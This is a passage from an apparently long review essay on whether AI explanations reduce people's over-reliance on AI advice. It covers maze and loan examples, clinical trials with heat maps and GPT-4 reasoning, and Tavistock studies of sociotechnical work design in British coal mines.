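The highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance in small or medium mazes, but it did in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is much quicker than solving it. When the researchers wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), people over-relied as much as they did with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced over-reliance.

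If an AI is wrong with probability p, a user loses L by accepting a mistake, and checking always leads to the right answer, then checking is worthwhile as long as the user values the effort at less than p × L. For an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort when the reward for a correct answer is 50 cents, and up to a fifth of a cent when the reward is one cent.

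If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, checking would be worth just one cent even with the larger reward. So as an AI improves, its users have less reason to look for the mistakes it still makes. In high-stakes work, employees also have less reason to check because they spend the effort, but most of the harm from a mistake falls on someone else. If a loan officer wrongly refuses Dana, the invented applicant, the officer may never find out, so L could be close to zero for the officer and very large for Dana.

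The maze studies show that an explanation can reduce over-reliance, but they tested this in conditions that strongly favored explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path would find the mistake. An explanation of a loan decision doesn't usually contain such an obvious sign of error.

### Why people follow explained advice

Automation bias is only one possible cause of over-reliance. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score without looking at the file shows automation bias, but one who studies the file and still misses the mistake does not. Researchers have several theories about why explanations often fail to help.

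People may rely more on an AI that explains itself because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. On this view, which Buçinca and colleagues favour, people form a general impression of the AI and rarely examine each explanation. This fits the law school questions, where people accepted wrong answers more often when an argument came with them. It fits the maze studies less well, since the written directions did not make people follow the AI more. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had deliberately removed other things that might encourage trust, for instance by always calling their system "the AI", while Bansal and colleagues had named theirs Marvin.

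Another theory is that explanations give people an illusion of understanding. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite several studies in which explanations made people more confident or made the AI seem more useful, and note that these effects do not necessarily lead to better decisions. These effects may not change decisions at all. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the short formula were more confident in the model by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. The second experiment did not find this increase in confidence.

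The third theory, which underlies the maze studies, is that people rely on the AI to save effort. Unlike the other two, it predicts that over-reliance will fall when checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences, and it fell in both cases.

Fok and Weld argue for a similar but stronger claim, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. The highlighted path helps because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A passage from a trusted source that contains the answer to a trivia question also helps. A list of the inputs that influenced a prediction generally does not, because it describes how the model works without showing whether the answer is right.

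They sorted the results of earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. In the table, a team is a person working with an AI:

| Could people verify the answer from the explanation? | Results | Team did better than the person or the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

Two of the three exceptions come from Bansal and colleagues. In all three, teams also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

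The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differed. Trivia questions and mazes have definite answers that a person can check on the spot, whereas many of the failures involved predicting outcomes such as reoffending or income. A better test would give people verifiable and unverifiable explanations for the same task. The comparison between highlighted and written paths comes close to this, and its result supports Fok and Weld.

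They also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether explanations improve decisions. This is plausible for a maze, where a correct path is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way. But the conclusion is wrong when people want to contest a decision. If CK's credit score was low because of her address, an explanation that names something else will mislead her, however easy it is to check.

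In high-stakes work, people often have to decide before anyone could know whether the AI is right. Nobody can verify on the day of a loan application that the applicant will repay, but people can check the facts behind a prediction, such as an applicant's income or whose prescriptions are on a patient's record. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some support for directing people to such facts. In this experiment, participants could use the AI's explanations, the underlying evidence or both. Those who used the explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the evidence more reported relying on the AI less. However, the correlation with using explanations was small, and people who already distrusted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

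### Averages and feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of this research. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed.

People did better with an AI than without one, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. It made no significant difference whether the AI explained its advice, whether it showed its confidence, or whether the participants were experts.

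The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. Working together produced better results than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were correct 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an employer might do more to calibrate trust by hiring and training knowledgeable staff than by buying better explanations.

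The finding about explanations has a weakness. It mostly compares different experiments, which varied in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so explanations could have helped in some and harmed in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found signs of this. They looked at whether participants learned the correct answer after each case:

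| | Number of results | Team compared with the better of person and AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues think people need to see outcomes before they can learn what an explanation reveals about the AI's reliability.

This is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is limited. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback and that none varied it experimentally. The positive estimate is uncertain enough that the true value could be zero, and it doesn't show that explanations caused the improvement. Bansal and colleagues told participants the correct answer after every question, and their human-AI teams did better than the person or the AI alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

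Feedback would also be hard to provide in much high-stakes work. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its staff can't find out which refusals were mistakes.

### The call to move beyond explainable AI

In February 2026, nearly fifty researchers from universities and technology companies argued in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field needs to change direction (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026). They focused on post hoc explanations meant to earn users' trust, leaving aside interpretable models, and accepted that explanation methods can help developers find bugs.

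Like Rudin, Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post hoc explanation, which typically uses a second, simpler model to stand in for the original, cannot match the original completely. They add that often nobody knows how closely the two match, which leaves users with no good reason to trust the explanation. They conclude that improving these explanations may only add to the confusion.

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field test an AI's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. Users could then rely on a system because it has performed well, as they rely on other technology they don't understand. Afroogh and colleagues would also continue research into how models work internally, but for specialists, without presenting the results as explanations of the world.

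An explanation does not have to represent the whole model. The lender can tell Dana that she would have got the loan with an income of $57,000, and can confirm this by rerunning the model with that figure. The statement is exactly true of the model even if nobody can understand how the model works. It doesn't show that the refusal was right, but Dana now knows that her income is worth checking. The highlighted path through the maze is another explanation that people can use without understanding the AI.

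Certification also misses some errors that explanations can help people find. The pneumonia network would have passed a test against outcomes at the hospitals that supplied its data. Experts could have caught the asthma error by comparing the network's predictions with medical knowledge, but only if they had thought to check asthma. Certification also wouldn't reveal a mistake in a particular person's record, which can make even a well-tested system wrong about her.

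The experiments mostly support Afroogh and colleagues on the narrower question of users' trust. Lists and highlights of influential inputs are among the most common explanations, but they have rarely helped people tell right advice from wrong. A lender that wants its loan officers to catch mistakes would probably do better to show them the applicant's latest payslip next to the income figure the model used, and give them time to compare the two.

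## Clinicians using AI that explains its diagnoses

Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI to let clinicians review its logic. Most experiments on reliance used online workers, who had no special knowledge of apartment prices or mazes. Clinicians should be more likely to notice when an explanation makes no sense.

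### Heat maps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read the symptoms and laboratory results of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and saw their chest X-rays. They then estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

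Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with it. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six, and from a model the researchers had trained to be biased for the other three. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

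Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Prediction and heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps revealed the bias to anyone who could read them. When the model was using age as a shortcut, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old people and is not a sign of pneumonia. Yet clinicians who saw these maps still did much worse than they had without AI. The maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and that improvement could be due to chance.

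Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. This is a little too strong, because the confidence interval for the recovery in accuracy runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The maps might have lowered accuracy slightly further or restored more than half of what was lost. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

These averages let us estimate how much bias would cancel out the benefit of the AI. If a share q of patients get biased predictions, clinicians with heat maps gain 4.4(1 − q) − 9.1q points overall, which is positive as long as q is below about 33%. Without heat maps, the limit is about 20%. A hospital's average accuracy could therefore improve even while the model seriously harmed patients over 80.

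A heat map shows where the model found something important but not what it found there. Colour over the ribs might mean the model was responding to bone density or to an infection behind the ribs, or that the map is imprecise. The asthma graph in the pneumonia risk model was easier to dispute because it showed a link between asthma and risk that any doctor could reject.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

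Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks et al., 2026) reports a study in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases, giving 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, and each had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

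A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, and the researchers did not correct its mistakes. One group saw little more than a diagnosis. Another saw the five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification. The third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
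|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7.

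Seeing the AI's step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped radiologists accept correct advice. Those who saw it followed correct advice 91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Both groups followed wrong advice about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, which is true compared with the list but not with the diagnosis alone.

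The clinicians who saw explanations also received more accurate diagnoses from the AI. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step, so a group that simply copied its answers would have gained 5 percentage points over the group that saw diagnoses alone.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. A statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning. They then looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally correct, or equally incorrect, in every format. Here the advantage was no longer significant:

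| Format | Accuracy in cases of equal correctness |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 89.6% |
| List of five | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.0% |

This check is fairer, but it is weak evidence on whether reasoning helps radiologists catch mistakes. The percentages are what we would expect if only eight of the 20 cases remained, and accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. I conclude that written reasoning probably makes radiologists more willing to accept good advice, but the study gives no good evidence that it helps them reject bad advice better than a diagnosis alone does.

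The list of possible diagnoses helped radiologists least, although they rated all three formats about equally helpful. This is surprising, because doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was further down the list. Radiologists usually went with the first choice anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. GPT-4's mistakes also differed between formats, so the list may have helped less because its mistakes were more plausible.

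### Why the two trials point different ways

The clearest comparison is between explained advice and the same kind of advice without an explanation. The table adds a study of brain tumours and one of insulin doses:

| Study | Explanation | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, accurate model | Heat map | 1.5 points more accurate |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Heat map | 2.3 points more accurate, not significant |
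| 35 neurosurgeons grading brain tumours | Heat map | 0.8 points more accurate, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues | List of five | 2.5 points less accurate |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points more accurate |
| Eight clinicians setting insulin doses | Ranked list of influential inputs | Dose error 0.12 units smaller, not significant |

The results differed partly because the AI was right more often in one trial than in the other. Spitzer and colleagues' model was more accurate than any of their groups of radiologists, so an explanation that made people agree with it more was likely to raise their accuracy. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the AI predictions came from biased models, and clinicians who agreed with those lowered their accuracy. The argument that explanations help people find an AI's errors depends on clinicians resisting wrong advice,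 and neither trial shows that explanations helped them do this.

The type of explanation probably matters too. A radiologist can check a written claim about a lesion against the scan, but a coloured patch on a heat map gives them no claim to check. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. However, neither trial compared heat maps with written reasoning on the same patients, so we can't separate the effect of the format from the effects of the cases and the models.

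### Other evidence on heat maps

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, evaluated explanations. In one study, neurosurgeons graded tumours on 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. When a heat map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

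Other studies in the review are no more encouraging. In a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on the AI, even with numerical details. An eye-tracking study found that doctors did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

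Clinicians nonetheless tend to like explanations. Ud Din and colleagues counted how many studies found a positive effect on each outcome:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

The last row should matter most to a hospital, but researchers have studied it less than the others. The results in the other rows are also tentative, because half of the 51 studies had about ten participants or fewer.

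The two positive safety results came from explanations designed to make doctors compare alternatives. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map. In the other, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think explanations based on examples are promising because they require active comparison. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The most rigorous study they cite for this had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it measured outcomes such as understanding, trust and satisfaction, not whether participants caught errors.

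### Experience and shuffled explanations

Expertise only partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. These figures may not carry over to hospitals, which might soon stop using a system that was wrong this often.

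Less experienced clinicians may also gain the most from explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first alone, then after seeing a dose recommended by an AI, and later after seeing that dose with a list of the factors behind it. The researchers measured how far the clinicians' doses were, on average, from those chosen by a panel of three specialists.

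| | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians with one to three years' experience became significantly more accurate when they received AI advice with explanations. Clinicians with only a few more years' experience hardly improved in accuracy but became more confident.

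He and colleagues then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In ten cases, they shuffled the factors and their effects without telling the clinicians, so the reasons given for the recommended dose made no medical sense. The benefit of the AI shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians.

This result is evidence against the theory that people respond only to the presence of an explanation, since these clinicians evidently read the explanations. But it also means that a bad explanation can discourage people from following good advice. The result is hard to interpret further because the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who became less confident after seeing a nonsensical explanation would count as having benefited less, even though doubt was a sensible response.

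The way He and colleagues made the explanations raises another problem. They started with a method related to Shapley values, then added rules from medical experts to remove explanations that seemed unreasonable. In one original explanation, rising blood sugar combined with a reduced insulin dose was a reason to give less insulin. In the revised version, it was a reason to give more, as doctors would expect. Experts judged 74.3% of the revised explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%.

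But those rules changed only the explanation, not the model that recommends the dose. If the model really was responding to rising blood sugar in the wrong way, the revised explanation hid a fault that the original had exposed. A similar rule would have made the pneumonia network appear to treat asthma as dangerous. Explanations that always match medical knowledge are pleasant to read, but they can't show when a model contradicts it.

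### When the AI is better than the doctor

The case for explaining an AI's diagnosis usually assumes that the doctor can improve on it, but doctors can do so less and less often. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access missed much of its potential benefit.

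Doctors will change their minds when given AI advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors watch a video of a patient with chest pain, answer questions about the patient's care, and then reconsider their answers after consulting GPT-4. Their scores rose by about 18 points. Some asked for more transparent reasoning and citations to the evidence, which would give them something to check.

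Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possibilities and settle on a diagnosis. The system was right in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians were right in 22% without references and in 36% with textbooks and the internet, according to Park Jeong-min's report for the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). In more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

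The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. Specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult, and the study did not include them, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). The study was also a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. Still, the gap is large, and much of the system's improvement comes from better underlying models, which developers continue to release.

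Suppose a general physician disagrees with such a system. Using the figures for the difficult cases, and assuming that the two make mistakes independently, we can work out who is likely to be right:

| Out of 100 cases | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong | 83 × 0.64 = 53 | 80 × 0.53 = 42 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 17 × 0.36 = 6 | 20 × 0.47 = 9 |

When only one of the doctor and the AI is right, the AI is right about 90% of the time in the difficult cases and 82% in the emergency cases. A doctor who overrules the AI whenever they disagree will do a great deal of harm. To improve on the AI in the difficult cases, she has to pick out the six where she is right from the 53 where the AI is. An explanation would have to be very informative to let her do that, and none of those in the trials above is nearly informative enough.

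This undermines the argument from trust, at least for general physicians facing hard cases. If the AI is nearly always the better judge, calibrated trust mostly means accepting its answer. But the doctor may still need to know which findings the diagnosis depends on. Someone has already collected and checked the facts in a written case, whereas in a hospital a blood test may belong to another patient, or a patient may not have mentioned a medicine. The AI cannot correct a mistake it has no way to detect. A doctor who knows which findings matter can repeat the crucial test, even if she could never have made the diagnosis herself.

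Patients deciding whether to have an operation will also want to know how certain the diagnosis is, what else it could be and which findings support it. A justification based on the test results may help them more than an account of how the AI agents reached agreement. The record of the agents' debate is readable, but it may not accurately show how they reached the diagnosis.

### Testing instead of explaining

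If doctors can't use explanations to tell when an AI is wrong, hospitals could focus on making sure that it rarely is. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued for this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), recommending thorough testing on different groups of patients. They thought explanation methods were too unreliable to justify a decision about an individual patient. With a heat map, for example, the doctor has to guess what mattered in the highlighted area, and people tend to assume that the model relied on what they would have looked for. They accepted that explanation methods can describe broadly how a model behaves, and that developers and auditors can use them to look for faults.

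Later trials have mostly supported them on heat maps. Testing would also have been a better defence against Jabbour and colleagues' biased model. A hospital that compared the model's predictions with the final diagnoses, separately for patients over and under 80, would have found the problem without heat maps. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, takes a similar approach. It lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool, including whether researchers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong and who is accountable, but not whether the tool explains its diagnoses.

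Critics reply that people have to know what to test for. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest. Like the asthma pattern, this link would hold up in tests at the same hospital, but it could fail if the hospital changed how it arranged religious visits or if a hospital with different customs adopted the model. Testing at the second hospital might reveal a drop in accuracy, but someone would still have to find out why.

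Ghassemi and colleagues could accept most of this, since it concerns developers and auditors, not doctors at the bedside. The remaining disagreement is about individual patients. Like certification, testing doesn't catch a mistake in one patient's record. An explanation can point to the relevant entry if it names findings a doctor can check.

Even developers cannot always tell from explanations why a model made a mistake. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends comparing the factors that contribute most to a model's correct predictions with those that contribute most to its mistakes. It warns that the two sets may overlap, in which case the comparison won't show what went wrong.

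Clinicians can also calibrate their trust in an AI without explanations. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI was more accurate on the easier X-rays and doctors on the harder ones. The AI also estimated its own uncertainty well. Having it read the X-rays first and pass the uncertain ones to doctors gave better results than using either alone. This approach does not help when a model is confident but wrong, as a biased one may be.

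Another approach is to warn the doctor. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that gave some doctors language model advice with deliberate errors, to see whether training in AI protects doctors from bad advice they are free to ignore. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tests a remedy that combines a reminder of the model's general accuracy with signals about the particular case. These signals could help doctors spend their limited time on the few patients who merit a second look, but only if the hospital gives them that time.

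## British coal mines and sociotechnical design

Whether a doctor has time for a second look depends on how the hospital organises her work, and a better model won't change that. In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London began studying this kind of problem in British coal mines. The mines show what can go wrong even when workers understand their machinery well.

Britain had recently nationalised its mines and badly needed coal. But output was not keeping pace with mechanisation, and absenteeism averaged 20%, Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, offered an explanation in a 1951 article. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, the article described how a technology that should have benefited the miners tore apart their social structure.

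Before mechanisation, small groups of miners handled every stage of getting the coal. Conveyor belts made it possible to work one long face, known as a longwall, and mine managers divided the work among dozens of men on three shifts. One shift cut under the coal and blasted it loose. The next shovelled it onto the conveyor, and the third moved the conveyor forward and extended the tunnels.

Each man now had a single task. A cutter went home before the men who shovelled the coal arrived, so he did not see how his work affected theirs, and they could not ask him to fix a bad cut. Trist and Bamforth described men on different shifts blaming one another, and men staying away from work to recover from the strain. Supervisors had to coordinate the whole cycle, and they became coercive.

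Bamforth had also found an alternative in a new seam at his old colliery, where groups of men swapped tasks and shifts and largely managed themselves, with high output and few absences. The regional coal board refused to let the research continue and objected to any mention of the seam in the article. The researchers had to go to another coalfield, Durham, to make a proper comparison.

### The same machinery, organised in two ways

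In *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revised version of two chapters from their 1963 book, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwalls in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both used the same cutting technology and had the same jobs to fill. The conventional longwall divided 38 men into 14 groups, each paid separately for its own task. The 41 men on the composite longwall shared their pay equally, took joint responsibility for everything, and rotated tasks and shifts by a scheme they had worked out themselves.

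| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the face spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed, all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts missed, no reason given | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

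The composite team produced about 50% more per man, but it also had thicker coal and a better haulage system. After adjusting for both (last row), its advantage was about 22%.

Most of the wasted time on the conventional longwall was spent on work that one group made for another. The cutters were paid by the yard and did not mind leaving coal for others to dig out. The fillers, who shovelled the coal, were paid by the ton and did not worry about where they put the roof supports. They also left an average of 11% of the coal behind, which the men who came to move the conveyor had to clear before they could start.

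Those men could see what the fillers had done, but they didn't object, because the mine paid them for the extra work. Better information would not have solved this problem, because someone who sees an error also needs a reason to correct it. This limits what we can learn about transparency from the mines.

The managers did not know they had a problem. They had recommended the conventional longwall to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, because over the years they had come to accept its output as natural. When they first saw the results, they did not believe the team's organisation could be the cause.

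The researchers found the waste by recording how each group spent its time. A hospital using a diagnostic model could likewise record what doctors do after they receive its advice, which findings they recheck, and how often they correct someone else's mistake. Even a completely faithful explanation of the model would not contain this information.

### Whether pay explains the difference

John Kelly, a critic of the Tavistock school, argued in 1978 that its researchers credited work design with gains that might have come from changes in pay and staffing. In his doctoral thesis, *Job redesign*, Kelly (1979) also examined whether redesigned jobs serve both workers and employers, and whether sociotechnical theory differs as much as its supporters think from scientific management, which breaks work into small, closely prescribed tasks.

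The coal comparison is open to this criticism. Staffing matters least, because the output figures are per man. Pay matters more, because up to 42% of what the composite team could earn depended on output. Its men lost money if they failed to finish the cycle, while the conventional groups could earn well even when theirs ran late. The composite team had also chosen its own members, which may have given it an advantage.

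A second comparison by Trist and colleagues answers part of the objection. They studied the composite longwall alongside the one next to it, which had the same machinery, pay agreement and number of men. Both teams were self-selected and composite, but on the second longwall each man mostly kept to one task and one workplace. The team that rotated consistently extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. Its absence rate was 8%, compared with 10% for the other team and 12% for the whole pit. When conditions got worse in the last five months, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but hardly changed in the team that rotated.

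The researchers thought the teams differed partly in what the men knew. Men who had worked every shift knew what each shift could manage, so they were content to let two or three shifts catch up on a delay. Men with fixed jobs tried to clear every delay before the next shift arrived, which added to the strain when the work got harder.

Pay cannot explain the difference between these two teams. But that difference is much smaller than the one between the conventional and composite longwalls, so pay may still explain a good part of the larger difference. A defender of sociotechnical design could reply that pay belongs to the social system, and that joint optimisation means changing it along with the jobs. That is fair, but then the comparison between the conventional and composite longwalls supports the whole package without showing which part of it worked.

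The number of sites is also small. Trist and colleagues acknowledged that comparing one longwall of each kind could show the direction of the effect but not its size, and they expected the best conventional teams to outperform the worst composite ones. An American mine tried self-managing groups in the 1970s, and Trist reports similar gains in productivity and safety. But the miners outside the experiment resented the privileges of those in it, and an attempt to extend the method to the whole mine failed.

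### Four principles applied to AI

Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, summarized its research in nine design principles in 1976. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) explains them in plain terms. Chris Clegg, a British psychologist, published a longer list in 2000 and added that systems should be simple and make problems visible. Four of their ideas relate directly to transparency.

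Cherns held that people should control a problem as close as possible to where it starts. In the overdose score case, a box for animal prescriptions on the pharmacy's form might have kept the dogs' medicines off their owner's record. An explanation of the score could only have helped a doctor notice the error later, when any clinic that had looked the woman up might already have acted on the score.

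Information should go first to the people who need it to act. Mumford contrasts this with companies that collect figures on a team's efficiency and send them to management instead of the team. If a hospital discovers that its model diagnoses pneumonia too often in patients over 80, the doctors treating those patients should hear about it before the committee that bought the model does.

Information about workers can be used against them. According to Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, British miners kept much of their autonomy as pay and machinery changed, but lost it when full automation brought surveillance systems that made their work transparent. Similarly, a log of the times a doctor overruled an AI could help her learn when she tends to be wrong, but her managers could also use it to discourage her from disagreeing with the AI.

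Another of Cherns's principles is to specify no more than is essential, which usually means giving a team clear goals and letting it choose the methods. A lender could require its loan officers to confirm an applicant's income before refusing her, but let them decide whether to phone her or ask for a payslip. This discretion works less well for the person affected by the decision. If the staff could also decide what to tell Dana, the invented loan applicant, she might never learn which income figure they had used, so she needs a fixed right to see it.

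Finally, the people who do the work should help design it. In the 1970s, Mumford helped clerks reorganise their work around new computer systems. Workers can be quick to see what a job needs. When a Tavistock researcher suggested to weavers in an Indian mill that a group of them might run a group of looms, they came back the next day with a plan. Nurses could likewise have helped design the imagined heart failure model, since they would have known whether anyone had time to follow up the patients it flagged. Staff can also reduce the need for explanations by helping to limit what a model decides, as they did at the Danish Business Authority.

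### Colleagues as a source of transparency

Researchers have since tried to find out which sociotechnical principles matter most in workplaces that use computers. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, describes how he and two colleagues developed eight heuristics, or rules of thumb. They took 173 items from 17 papers on sociotechnical design and five related fields, such as privacy and job design, and grouped them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign 306 real problems from 13 cases, in areas including health care, manufacturing and education, to these categories. They looked for problems that fitted no category and for categories that overlapped, and reduced the 13 categories to eight.

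Only one of the 13 cases involved AI. Herrmann therefore reviewed 18 papers on human-centred AI and used them to revise the list. The right-hand column gives one of his additions for each heuristic:

| Heuristic | An addition for AI |
|---|---|
| People can see how work is progressing and get feedback on it | They can experiment with the AI to learn how it behaves |
| People can vary how they do a task | They can choose when to use AI and can veto its output |
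| People can communicate easily | They always know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI |
| People get the information they need | They can trace an AI's output to the information behind it |
| The benefits of a task justify the effort | This includes the effort of supervising the AI |
| Demands, skills and the system's features fit together | The organisation helps staff use transparency and ensure fairness |
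| Tasks are divided efficiently and serve a whole goal | The costs of training, retraining and supervising the AI count too |
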